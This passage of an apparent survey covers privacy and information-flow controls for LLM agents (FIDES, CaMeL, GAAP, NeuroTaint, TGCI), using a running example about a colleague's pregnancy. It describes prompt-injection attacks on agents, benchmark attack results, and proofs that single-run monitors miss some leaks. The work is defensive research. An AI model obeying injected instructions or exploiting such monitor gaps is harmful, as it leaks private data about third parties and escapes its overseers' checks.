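Tom can't use this summary to choose hotel rooms, although Ravi would have allowed it. The obligations are a more serious problem, because nobody can both delete the summary after the trip and keep it for the audit. Whoever holds it is certain to break one of these obligations, whereas a summary whose reader lists have nobody in common is useless but doesn't make anyone break a rule. A system should therefore check for conflicts before it combines anything, and keep the two facts in separate documents if it finds one.

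### Facts with more than one owner

So far, each fact has been labeled as if it belonged to one person. Ravi's budget is already a difficult case, because the company set it and may want a say in who sees it.

In the model, the owner is also a source of the data, so when Priya lets anyone be told about Maya's pregnancy, the result is a policy owned by Priya that lists everyone as a reader. Maya has no policy, and under Myers and Liskov's rules, anyone without a policy counts as having allowed every reader. Making a label stricter needs no special authority, so Tom's assistant can add {Maya: Tom}, a policy owned by Maya that lists only Tom as a reader. After that, only Maya or a program acting for her can add readers to it.

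Some facts are about two people from the start. Suppose Lena and Dan are secretly a couple and ask Tom to book them one room. The planner can't write a separate message from Lena's data alone, because the fact that they are sharing concerns them both. The label could contain a policy from each:

{Lena: Tom, planner, hotel; Dan: Tom, planner, hotel}

The planner can now book the room, but it needs consent from both Lena and Dan to tell anyone else. In other cases, either person's consent may be enough. Stefan and colleagues give the example of a couple's joint tax return, which either partner should be able to see. Myers and Liskov's labels can express this only with an invented group, such as "LenaDan", that either member can act for. Stefan and colleagues instead write labels as logical formulas, in which Lena ∧ Dan requires both people's consent and Lena ∨ Dan requires only one's.

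This system joins two labels by connecting their formulas with ∧. If the planner combines a fact that either Lena or Dan can release with Ravi's budget, the result has the label (Lena ∨ Dan) ∧ Ravi. Ravi and at least one of the couple must agree, but not necessarily at the same time. If Ravi agrees first, the label becomes Lena ∨ Dan, and the information stays protected until one of them agrees too.

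The formulas can let either person release shared information or require both to agree, but someone has to choose the rule. If either Lena or Dan could release their secret, Dan could announce the relationship without asking Lena. If both people always had to agree, the employee with the bullying manager would need the manager's consent to report him. Requiring both people's consent is a sensible default for a secret like Lena and Dan's, but the policy needs an exception for complaints.

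## Can conditions be followed through a language model and its tools?

The rules for combining labels depend on software being able to tell which facts went into a message. This is possible in an ordinary program because each line specifies the values it uses. But a language model receives its whole prompt as one stream of text, and no outside program can see which parts shaped a given sentence. *GIF* (2026), which proposes a way to measure that influence, notes that any fragment of a prompt may weakly affect any later one. Systems therefore have to treat a model's output as carrying the labels of all its inputs.

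Suppose Tom asks his planning agent to arrange Maya's meals, and the agent opens his trip notes:

| Entry | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Maya is allergic to nuts | Tom, planner, hotel |
| Maya is pregnant | Tom, planner |
| Ravi's team can spend €80 a head | Tom, planner, finance |

The model then proposes one tool call:

`send_message(to: hotel, text: "Maya is allergic to nuts")`

Maya agreed to exactly this message. But all three entries were in the prompt, so a cautious system combines their labels, finds that only Tom and the planner may read the result, and blocks the call. A system that relied on the model to report which entry it had used would send the message. It would also send "Maya isn't drinking at the moment" if the model attributed that to the allergy entry. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system that copies labels with messages between agents, avoids this mistake because it never removes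 a label on the basis of a model's explanation.

Several research groups have tried to allow the permitted message while still blocking the other one. Most were working on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. So their systems often track whether information is trustworthy as well as who may read it.

### Checking each call against the labels

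*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Each tool result carries labels that show who may read it and whether its source is trusted. FIDES also labels the prompt and makes that label stricter as new material enters. Before a tool call sends information out, FIDES can check that every recipient is a permitted reader. For calls with serious consequences, it can also require that only trusted information influenced the choice of call.

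With a running label alone, FIDES would still block Tom's message. It gets around this by keeping restricted values out of the prompt:

1. The model asks to read the notes. FIDES stores the three entries and gives the model only their names, such as `notes.allergy`.
2. The model proposes `send_message(to: hotel, text: notes.allergy)`.
3. FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and checks that value's own label. The hotel is a permitted reader, so the message goes.

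If the model had asked to send `notes.pregnancy`, the check would have failed.

When the model needs to know something about a hidden value to choose its next step, FIDES can pass the value to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may let the main model read it while still hiding longer text. Costa and colleagues reason that such a small answer is of little use for injecting instructions or stealing data. That makes sense for a password or a contract, but whether Maya is pregnant is itself a yes-or-no question, so one bit is enough to reveal it.

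FIDES relies on correct labels and policies, and on the software that enforces them. It also treats the user's message as trusted and normally labels it public. If Tom types "Maya's pregnant and allergic to nuts" into the prompt, neither fact is restricted unless the developer has set a stricter default.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o fell for 152 planted attacks. With label checks, none succeeded, but the checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

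| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings. The ordinary agent completed 42% under the same checks and 84% without them. FIDES did badly on travel partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variable names. Its travel score rose to 68% with o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning.

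These tests are more relevant to hijacked agents than to Maya's case. FIDES hid values only when they came from an untrusted source, never because they were confidential, so the results don't show how many useful messages it would block if it also hid private facts.

### Writing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model write a program before it sees any data. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives Tom's request and writes the program. A quarantined model interprets whatever the program reads, but can't change the program. For Tom's request, the program might be:

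```
notes = read_notes("work trip")
allergy = extract("Maya's food allergy", notes)
send_message(hotel, allergy)
```

The quarantined model carries out the second line. As the program runs, CaMeL keeps a record of where each value came from and who may receive it. At the third line, it compares that record with the policy for the messaging tool. An instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return the wrong allergy, but it couldn't add a fourth line that emails the office.

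The result still depends on how Tom keeps his notes. If each fact has its own field, the program can take the allergy with its own list of readers. If all three facts are in one paragraph, the quarantined model can pick out the allergy, but a cautious system has to treat the model's answer as derived from the whole paragraph, so the message to the hotel is blocked again.

CaMeL can enforce a separate policy for each tool. One policy might allow only permitted readers to receive a message, and another might require a payment address to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang point out that the system's protection therefore depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly. CaMeL also has to trust the user's request and the model that writes the program.

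Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-5. CaMeL completed 64.6% of tasks with a single attempt and 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times, compared with 80.1% for an unprotected agent. Rewriting can repeat actions, since a program that fails halfway may already have sent a message that the next version sends again. Stanley and colleagues did not test CaMeL against attacks, because their privacy tests needed features that CaMeL lacks.

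Some tasks don't fit this design. If Tom says "do whatever the hotel's email asks", the privileged model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

### Recording who has been told what

Stanley and colleagues also built a system of their own, called GAAP. It treats the company that runs the language model as one more outside party that shouldn't receive private data without permission. GAAP is meant to run on the user's own computer and keeps private values in a database there. The model receives the names of the entries but not their contents. Tom's message would go through these steps:

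1. Tom asks the agent to tell the hotel about Maya's allergy, without saying what it is.
2. The model writes a program that fetches `maya_allergy` and sends it to the hotel.
3. GAAP looks for a stored decision about that item and that recipient. It finds none, so it pauses and asks Tom.
4. Tom agrees. GAAP stores the permission, sends the message, and records the item, recipient, time and tool call in a disclosure log.

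Tom has to be careful when naming entries, because GAAP treats the names as public. An entry called `maya_pregnancy` would reveal Maya's pregnancy to the model's provider even if no program ever fetched the value. GAAP also gives no guarantee for private information that the user types into the prompt.

GAAP also uses the disclosure log in later tasks. Suppose the hotel sends Tom a booking confirmation, and he asks his agent to forward it to the group. His request doesn't mention allergies, but the log shows that the hotel was told about Maya's allergy. GAAP therefore assumes that anything the hotel sends back may contain that information, and asks Tom before forwarding the confirmation to the group. This can stop a transitive disclosure that passes through GAAP, but not one where the hotel emails the group directly.

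By default, GAAP assumes that a service may return anything it has ever received. To avoid the many unnecessary questions this would cause, people can add annotations about how a service behaves. For example, someone might specify that an airline's replies can include a passenger's name but never her password. GAAP relies on these annotations being correct, so a mistake in one could let private information out. Stanley and colleagues hope that an open-source community will write and check them.

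Each permission allows or denies one item for one recipient, with no limit on purpose or time. If Tom lets the hotel know about Maya's allergy for this trip, GAAP will allow the same disclosure next year without asking him, unless he chose "just once" or has since removed the permission.

GAAP blocked every attack in a test with 20 tasks and three kinds of planted instruction. One attack swapped the user's phone number for a social security number. It was possible in only two tasks, but it succeeded in both against two other defences that relied on a language model's judgement. GAAP completed 76.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 81.0% for an unprotected agent, and took 13% longer on average.

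On AgentDojo, GAAP completed 64.6% of tasks, more than 15 percentage points below the unprotected agent. This is hard to reconcile with Stanley and colleagues' statement that GAAP has no significant impact on usefulness. On GAAP's own set of 20 tasks, it also interrupted the user 39 times. Interruptions should become rarer as GAAP stores more decisions, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can cause "confirmation fatigue". If users approve every request without reading it, even a system that enforces their approvals perfectly gives them little protection.

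### Ignoring inputs that had no effect

Much of the lost work comes from labels on information the model never used. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which inputs influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those inputs alone. The second prompt for Tom's message would contain Maya's allergy but not her pregnancy or Ravi's budget, so the new message could have a less restrictive label. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the rewritten answers were about as useful as the originals.

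*Sightline* estimates influence and drops labels. This gives weaker protection than writing the answer again from a prompt that omits the secret, because the original answer may still contain the secret if the estimate is wrong. A model can't copy a fact that is missing from its prompt, although the choice of what to leave out could itself reveal something.

*GIF* instead measures how much an observer could learn about an input from the output. A system could then act only when that amount passed some threshold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this kind of graded label as one direction for research. The threshold would be hard to set in Maya's case, because even a small hint may be enough to convince a colleague who already suspects that she is pregnant.

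### Looking for influence after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that analyses an agent's log after the agent has finished. It starts with a risky action, such as sending an email, and works out whether information from an earlier source affected that action. It first looks for a random code that it had added to the source. If the code is missing, it searches for copied wording and then for passages with a similar meaning. It also compares the source in small pieces, since one relevant sentence might otherwise be missed in a long document.

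A source can affect an action even if none of its words appear in that action. When the text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have acted the same way. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action. This catches some cases that a text search would miss, but it depends on the accuracy of the model's prediction.

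Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow of information. It missed 13 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, so it found 93.5% of the flows and 92.1% of its reports were correct. FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms on the same scenarios, though its designers built it to block forbidden calls rather than to explain influence afterwards.

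Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses occurred when repeated rewording or later retrieval had weakened the resemblance to the source. Agents do the same to Maya's information when they summarise it, store it and retrieve it for another task. Most of the false alarms involved text on the same topic as the source, or facts a model could have supplied from general knowledge. A message about food safety in pregnancy could therefore look like a leak even if the agent had written it for another guest.

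The benchmark mainly covers material from attackers, so the error rates could differ for private facts. NeuroTaint also works only after the agent has acted, so it might show Maya how her colleagues found out, but it could not prevent it.

### Giving the model placeholders

Another approach gives the model placeholders instead of private values. *AOHP* (2026) replaces each value with a placeholder that shows its type and a random identifier, such as "food-allergy-41" for Maya's allergy. The model can then write "Please note Maya's allergy: food-allergy-41". As the message leaves, a trusted program checks the policy, asks the user for approval if necessary, and then replaces the placeholder with "nuts".

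Placeholders work well for payment cards and home addresses, because it usually doesn't matter if the model knows the user has one. But a placeholder named "pregnancy-42" reveals what Maya wants to keep private. A vaguer name would help, although *SlotGuard* (2026), which protects file paths and passwords in a similar way, warns that a value's format and the surrounding text can also reveal information.

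Tests of these systems may not count indirect hints as leaks. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) checks whether a protected value appears in messages to the model's provider, either exactly or with minor changes in form. If the protected value were "pregnant", a message saying that Maya is off wine until March would pass this check.

The model also can't reason about a value it doesn't have, so it can't infer from "health-42" that the kitchen should leave out raw fish. The trusted program would need its own rule for this, or Tom would have to store the list of foods as a separate entry.

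The model may still put the right placeholder in a field where it doesn't belong. The hotel's booking form might have an optional box for special occasions, and an agent could add the pregnancy there. *ArguShield* (2026) checks each proposed tool call for values that the task or the recipient doesn't justify, even when the call is valid and would complete the task. This check depends on judging what the kitchen needs, which models often got wrong in the benchmarks.

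### Leaks through the choice of action

A planner that orders a tasting menu if Ravi's budget is above €60 a head, and a buffet otherwise, creates an implicit flow. Its message never mentions the budget, so FIDES may not block it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers information that passes directly into tool calls, but not what an observer can infer from the calls an agent chooses to make. They think closing this gap would mean blocking almost any public action after the agent had read something confidential.

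Girrens and Wang built SPA to track this kind of leak. A model writes a complete plan in a small programming language, and SPA checks every branch before any tool runs. Each step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that led to it:

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p)

Here pc is the label in force before the branch, p is the condition, and λ(p) is the condition's label. Joining pc and λ(p) gives pc′, which applies to every step inside the branch. In the menu example, the condition uses Ravi's budget, so both requests to the hotel carry his label. The hotel isn't one of his permitted readers, so SPA rejects the plan. SPA would reject it even if both branches ordered the same buffet and the hotel would learn nothing about his budget.

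SPA completed 29.0% of AgentDojo tasks with its label checks on and 53.0% with them off. None of 949 attacks succeeded with the checks on, but only four succeeded without them, because writing the whole plan in advance already prevented most hijacking. Both results come from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

In that test, the label checks prevented four attacks but also blocked nearly half the useful work. Most of the rejected plans failed because they used untrusted data in an action that required trusted input, not because they revealed a secret. A version that enforced only Maya's and Ravi's limits on readers might complete more tasks, but Girrens and Wang did not test one.

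### Use for the wrong purpose

Maya let Tom use the fact that she is pregnant only to arrange safe meals. Purpose labels like Hayati and Abadi's can enforce part of that condition by keeping the information from programs that declare a different purpose. It is much harder to tell whether the information has affected some other decision.

Suppose Tom asks the agent to choose between the thermal baths and a museum for the group's free afternoon. With everything else the same, the agent chooses the museum if Maya is pregnant and the baths if she isn't. Her pregnancy has affected a decision that has nothing to do with meals, but the proposal to visit a museum looks ordinary.

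Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, define this kind of violation by comparing two runs of an agent, a and b. The runs must satisfy the following rule:

If low(a) = low(b) and D(hi(a)) = D(hi(b)), then α(obs(a)) = α(obs(b)).

In this rule, low is the task and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive information available to the agent. D selects the part of hi that the agent may use for this purpose. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α picks out the features that matter to the policy. In the example, D leaves out Maya's pregnancy, so the two runs have the same permitted inputs. Their proposals should therefore match, but one is for the museum and the other is for the baths.

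A monitor that sees only one run can't detect this without sometimes blocking innocent behaviour. Any single run satisfies the rule, because it gives the same result as itself. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore allow both the museum and the baths, so it misses the violation. Pandey and colleagues prove that this holds whatever method the monitor uses, so a more capable language model would not solve the problem.

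They illustrated the result with an agent that may tell people when its user is free, but may not let the reason for a busy slot affect which times it offers. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged the agent's actions one at a time. Eight never blocked the violation in 30 trials. Kimi K2.6 blocked it in three, but also blocked one of 30 harmless cases. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation every time, and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 trials.

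Pandey and colleagues also compared published agent defences. They judged that CaMeL covers five of their eight kinds of authorisation failure and FIDES covers seven, but that neither covers this one. They based these ratings on the published designs and did not run either system.

Agents may not usually misuse information in this way. In 80 runs of the scheduling test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never let the hidden reason affect the times it offered. An early analysis wrongly counted a difference in wording between otherwise identical offers as a leak. Most agents' answers also vary somewhat from run to run, so a difference between two answers doesn't prove that the secret caused it. An auditor therefore needs many runs and can reach only a statistical conclusion.

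A developer who wants to detect these violations can accept some false alarms, audit many runs later, or compare runs while the agent is working. SPA takes the first approach, rejecting some plans that would reveal nothing. NeuroTaint's neutral replacement is a rough form of comparison, though it has a model predict the second run instead of carrying it out.

It is simpler to keep the information away from decisions that shouldn't use it. The agent choosing the afternoon activity could receive the group's timetable and budget but none of Maya's health information, so her pregnancy can't influence the proposal. But the agent may well choose the thermal baths, and Maya would have to find her own excuse not to go. She might have preferred to let Tom use the information for activities too, but he would need to ask her.

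### Enforcing Maya's conditions instead of Tom's

These systems mostly enforce rules set by the user or the developer. GAAP prompts Tom to say whether his colleagues may be told about Maya's allergy, and allows the disclosure if he says yes. CaMeL enforces policies that a developer wrote in advance. FIDES could enforce a list of readers that Maya chose, but somebody would have to put that list in the label.

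The starting labels could give Maya some protection. In their tests, Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients may read it. If Maya emailed Tom, her colleagues couldn't read the email, even if nobody had written a rule against it. The hotel couldn't read it either until someone added it as a reader. But if Priya emailed Tom about the pregnancy, the permitted readers would be Priya and Tom, and Maya would have no say.

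GAAP could enforce Maya's conditions if its database kept them separate from Tom's, as Myers and Liskov's labels do, and allowed a disclosure only when both permitted it. The entries would also need a purpose and an expiry date, so that permission for this trip didn't carry over to the next one.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) partly addresses this by letting data subjects register labels themselves. It can also infer labels from contact lists or existing access rules. Before information leaves, ordinary code rather than the model checks where it is going and decides whether to allow it. Maya would still need to know that Tom's agent held information about her and have a way to reach its settings.

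If Tom's agent finds Maya's facts in an email, GAAP may be able to trace them only to that email. It would prompt Tom to decide whether to send the email's contents to the hotel, without showing that they include Maya's pregnancy. A model could divide the email into separate facts, but any mistakes would end up in the labels that the rest of the system relies on.

Whether Maya's conditions are followed also depends on who controls the software. GAAP is designed to protect Tom on his own computer, and it lets him change his permissions whenever he likes. If Maya's conditions were in the same database as his permissions, he could change them too. Their employer could run the system on a server that Tom can't alter, but then Maya would have to trust her employer with the news that she is pregnant.

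Even a system that Tom couldn't override would control Maya's information only until it reached the hotel. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. For Maya's label to keep working, the hotel's agent would have to accept it, interpret it in the same way, and apply it to every tool and agent that later handled the information about her allergy.

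## How far does permission reach when one agent hands work to another?

Checking each message separately can miss a transitive disclosure, such as when the hotel's agent copies Maya's nut allergy into the group's booking confirmation. It can also miss a cumulative one, such as when the wine-tasting and thermal-baths lists together suggest that she is pregnant. To catch both, a system has to consider where an item will go next and what each recipient already has.

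### Forwarding without an attacker

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured how far information spreads during ordinary work. They ran each of 485 scenarios from AgentLeak with several arrangements of agents. The smallest had two agents and the others had four to ten, but the larger arrangements didn't widen any permissions.

With no attack, the protected value reached one of the added agents in 35% of scenarios when a coordinator directed six workers. The figure was about 45% when all the agents could write to one another, and 50% in a two-level hierarchy. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60% and 63%. Adding agents therefore changed who received the information much more than whether it leaked.

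The number of agents didn't reliably predict the risk, since a group of four that could all write to one another leaked slightly more than a group of ten. Changing the software that passes messages between agents mattered more. It altered the leak rate by a factor of about 150, so these percentages can't predict what would happen in Tom's system.

### Judging a release by where it will go

Wu and colleagues designed Task-Graph Contextual Integrity to settle these questions before an item leaves memory. It uses a plan of who will pass information to whom and a record of what each recipient already has.

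The plan is a graph, G = (V, E, τ, π). V is the set of agents and E is the set of planned hand-offs. τ gives each agent's subtask, and π gives the rule for each hand-off, such as that the hotel may use meal requests only to arrange meals. The graph connects two agents only if the task requires a hand-off between them, even if they can message each other.

The record, D(v), lists what the system has delivered to recipient v so far. The test for releasing an item is then

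TGCI(d, a, P) = ⋀ CI(d, u, v, a, ρ | D(v)), taken over every hand-off u → v in P.

Here d is the subject, a is the type of information, and P is the part of the graph through which the item may travel. ρ is the transmission principle, which combines the rule for the hand-off with the recipient's subtask. CI is a language model's judgement of whether one transfer is proper under the five parameters of contextual integrity, given what v already holds. ⋀ joins these judgements with "and", so one improper transfer anywhere in P makes the whole release improper.

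The result depends on how much of the graph P covers, for which Wu and colleagues offer two modes. In Full-Scope Mode, P includes everything downstream of the agent that requested the item. If any later hand-off would be improper, the item never leaves memory. In Auto-Region Mode, the system follows each path outward from memory and stops at the first improper hand-off. The item may circulate within these limits, and a gate removes it from any message that crosses them.

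### Maya's facts in both modes

Suppose the plan for Tom's trip has four hand-offs. Tom's notes also hold the foods Maya avoids as a separate entry, without the reason.

| Hand-off | Nut allergy | Pregnancy | Foods to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory → planning agent | Proper | Proper | Proper |
| Planning agent → hotel's agent | Proper | Improper | Proper |
| Planning agent → group, in the itinerary | Improper | Improper | Improper |
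| Hotel's agent → group, in the confirmation | Improper | Improper | Improper |

Full-Scope Mode blocks all three items because each would be handed off improperly at some later step. This keeps them from everyone in the office, but also from the kitchen, so Maya may be served nuts. In Auto-Region Mode, the allergy and the food list reach the planning agent and the hotel's agent, while the gate keeps them out of the itinerary and the confirmation. The pregnancy reaches only the planning agent.

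Tom could make Full-Scope Mode work by having a separate agent handle meals and write only to the hotel, and having the hotel send its confirmation only to him. Every hand-off of the allergy and the food list would then be proper. The pregnancy would still stay in memory, which does no harm if the food list already exists.

Without that separate entry, the planning agent would have to work out the list from the pregnancy. In Wu and colleagues' theory, a less revealing version of an item may go wherever the item itself may go, but no further. The hotel is outside the region for the pregnancy, so the list would need a new judgement before the planning agent could send it to the hotel.

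The gate lets a message through without checking its content if the list has no items for that hand-off, and it blocks any message to a recipient outside the plan. Otherwise, it splits the message into separate claims and looks for the protected value. Small language models then check whether any claim implies the protected fact or follows from it. "Maya is expecting" should fail this check, but "Maya will skip the tasting" could pass, because people skip tastings for many reasons.

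The record of earlier disclosures is meant to deal with such hints. Once the group has received the wine-tasting list, the judge sees that list when considering the one for the baths. The system also counts items it has approved but not yet delivered, so the second list is still checked against the first when both come up in the same minute.

Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming that if an item is acceptable for someone who knows more, it is acceptable for someone who knows less. This is usually but not always true. A colleague who knows that Maya is taking antibiotics will assume that is why she refuses wine, while one who doesn't know may guess that she is pregnant. The record is also incomplete because it covers only what the system delivered. If a colleague noticed at lunch that Maya had stopped drinking coffee, the record would not include it.

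### Results on MAPLE-Bench

To test the two modes, Wu and colleagues built MAPLE-Bench, a set of 144 invented cases in healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. In each case, four agents work through a task and pass their results to a final recipient. They share 30 items of information, but only seven help to answer the five multiple-choice questions that measure their success. An attacker controls one agent in 108 of the cases and two in the other 36.

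The comparison included two simpler defences. One judges an item only when it leaves memory, taking account of what the immediate recipient already holds. The other judges every transfer as it happens. In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transfers:

| Defence | Mean unauthorised disclosures per case | Mean distinct improper items seen by compromised agents | Questions answered correctly |
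|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| Check on leaving memory, with history | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| Check at every transfer | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region Mode | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope Mode | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

Checking every transfer still left 6.11 disclosures, which is surprisingly high. A perfect judge would catch each improper hand-off as it happened, without looking ahead, so these disclosures must come from mistakes in judging or detecting information. Looking ahead probably helps because the system decides while the item is still a clean entry in memory, before several agents have reworded it.

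Both modes require a lot of checking for five multiple-choice questions. The judge processed an average of 133,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in Auto-Region Mode and 144,500 in Full-Scope Mode. Full-Scope Mode used more because agents that didn't get what they needed from memory kept making requests.

Keeping the loss of accuracy small also depended on having a good judge. When Haiku was both agent and judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% with no protection to 68.4% in Auto-Region Mode and 62.2% in Full-Scope Mode. When Luna was both, it fell from 94.7% to 92.2% and 88.1%. With Luna as the judge, the Haiku agents had done nearly as well with protection as without it, so most of the loss seems to come from the Haiku judge blocking information the agents should have had.

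The method assumes that the plan stays fixed while the agents work, but real agents often change their plans. If the hotel is full and the planning agent tries another, the graph is out of date. Wu and colleagues leave this problem to later work. They also assume that all messages and memory requests pass through the system. The hotel's own mail probably won't, so Tom's assistant should ask the hotel to send its confirmation only to Tom.

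Finally, the researchers wrote both the rules that the judge applied and the answers used to score it, and they acknowledge that these may be incomplete or reflect one culture's assumptions. The test therefore shows how well a model applies rules that are already written, whereas Tom's assistant would first have to get the rules from Maya.

### When harmless answers add up

All the cases in MAPLE-Bench include pairs of facts that a recipient should not hold together. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied this danger by itself in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one example, one agent holds a table linking customer numbers to names, another holds a table of purchases, and a third holds a table of insurance claims. Someone who gets an answer from each agent can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

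Their 119 scenarios pair a harmful combination like this with a harmless one, so that a defence can't succeed by refusing everything. The attacker, running on Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask them, so the results show roughly how much a well-prepared attacker could learn. They provide little evidence of what a curious colleague would find by chance.

The table gives the share of harmful combinations that the attacker failed to complete, followed by the share of harmless ones that succeeded:

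| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Reasoning about what the questioner wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Several votes by one agent | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Votes by several agents that share their histories | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Qwen and Gemini probably weren't detecting the danger at all when they relied on reasoning alone. The attacker failed on 31% of Qwen's harmful combinations, but 31% of the harmless ones also failed. The better defences distinguished between the two, but not reliably. The best result came from Gemini with shared histories and voting, which handled both halves of a pair correctly 62% of the time.

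Patil and colleagues conclude that voting among several agents gives the best balance. It did for Gemini, but Qwen scored slightly higher with several votes by one agent, and GPT-5 did marginally better when each agent only kept a history of the questions. Voting among agents also spreads information it is meant to protect, because the agents must share what each has been asked and has answered.

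All the defences below the first row also received a description of the dangerous combination. To provide one, Tom would have to know in advance that a list for a wine tasting and a list for thermal baths together reveal something. If he had thought of that, he could have left Maya's absence out of one of them.

It is unclear how often separate pieces of information happen to reveal a secret when combined. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this in their own scenarios by pooling what pairs of agents had seen, when neither agent held the secret. Across 172,949 pairs, their automatic judge reported 503 cases in which the pair could reconstruct it, but they checked all 503 by hand and rejected every one. They also found no such cases when they combined pairs of channels.

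The two results are compatible because Patil and colleagues built scenarios in which the pieces of information were certain to fit together, and Ogundoyin and Ikram did not. Ordinary messages may rarely contain the parts of a bank account number. But a colleague can guess a pregnancy from two attendance lists and some common knowledge, and searching for a specific missing value was a poor way to test for such guesses. Ogundoyin and Ikram warn that other scenarios could produce different results.

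Another option is to cap how much a recipient can learn in total. *MNC* (2026) gives each exchange between agents a disclosure budget and ends the exchange when the budget runs out. Loosening the budget raised task success from 42% to 57%, while leakage to the strongest attacker rose from 1.2% to 4.8%. Loosening it further increased leakage without helping the task. A budget doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous combinations, but someone has to decide how much of it each disclosure uses up. The wine-tasting list would need to use up a lot for Maya and only a little for a colleague who never drinks.

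### The cost of blocking too much

A system that sends nothing to anyone has a perfect record on privacy, and Maya still gets nuts in her dinner. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, therefore score each forbidden use together with a permitted one that the task needs:

C = (1 − D) × A

D is 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead, and A is 1 if the permitted use does. C is 1 only if the system blocks the forbidden use and allows the permitted one, so a system that refuses everything scores zero on C.

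Their main experiment splits a record among several agents, none of which holds enough to identify it. Another agent puts the pieces together and proposes sending the result. Zhang and colleagues kept the pieces, the proposal and the policy constant and changed only what the reviewer could read. A reviewer that examined each piece separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that examined the pieces together allowed none. Both allowed the same number of permitted actions, 459 of 480.

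A related test uses two values of the same kind, one that the agent may send and one that it may not. A reviewer that knew only each value's kind usually withheld the forbidden one, but never did so while also delivering the permitted one. When the reviewer could identify each value and ordinary code enforced its decision, both outcomes were right about 99% of the time. Maya's allergy and her pregnancy are both health information, so a rule about "health data" would let the agent send both or neither, although the hotel is allowed to have only one of them.

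The reviewer has to recognise a record from its pieces, and this became harder as the pieces were spread across more agents. When Zhang and colleagues divided a record among as many agents as possible, the reviewer couldn't identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, although every field was still there. The system allowed those actions by default. Blocking everything it didn't recognise would have blocked permitted uses too.

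Zhang and colleagues built these scenarios to show how the failure works, so the 413 is not an estimate of how often it happens. In a smaller test, models wrote the messages that carried the pieces. The forbidden value came together in only 3 of 60 cases, and the system stopped all three. But it delivered the permitted value in only 15 of the 60, because the models often failed to assemble it or to finish the task. The method also checks only for values registered in advance, so it can detect that "12" and "34" form the access code 1234 but not that two attendance lists together reveal a pregnancy.

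Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar benefit from taking the recipient into account. Their filter searches a message for protected values, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes them only if not. It left 29% of unauthorised disclosures in place, about the same as removing every protected value whoever the recipient is. But it preserved 94% of permitted disclosures, compared with 21% for blanket removal. Knowing the recipient doesn't help with values the filter fails to detect, which accounted for nearly all the remaining leaks.

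### Tom's authority and Maya's consent

Besides information, agents hand each other authority, usually as a token that lets the next agent act for the user. The token doesn't prove that everyone concerned has agreed, though it is easy to mistake it for proof.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes the common form, an on-behalf-of token, which names the user and the acting agent in separate fields. The hotel's server can therefore identify the planning agent as working for Tom. Further fields can record a chain of agents, but no standard ready for everyday use lets every server along the chain trace it back to the person who started it. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), such tokens are used to decide one question: "may this client act for this user against this resource?" Here the client is the planning agent, the user is Tom, and the resource is the hotel's booking system, so the question doesn't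 cover Maya.

Newer designs control the chain more tightly. KrishnaSaiReddy Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, who is not the Patil of the experiments on combined answers, describes one for American government agencies. Each token contains:

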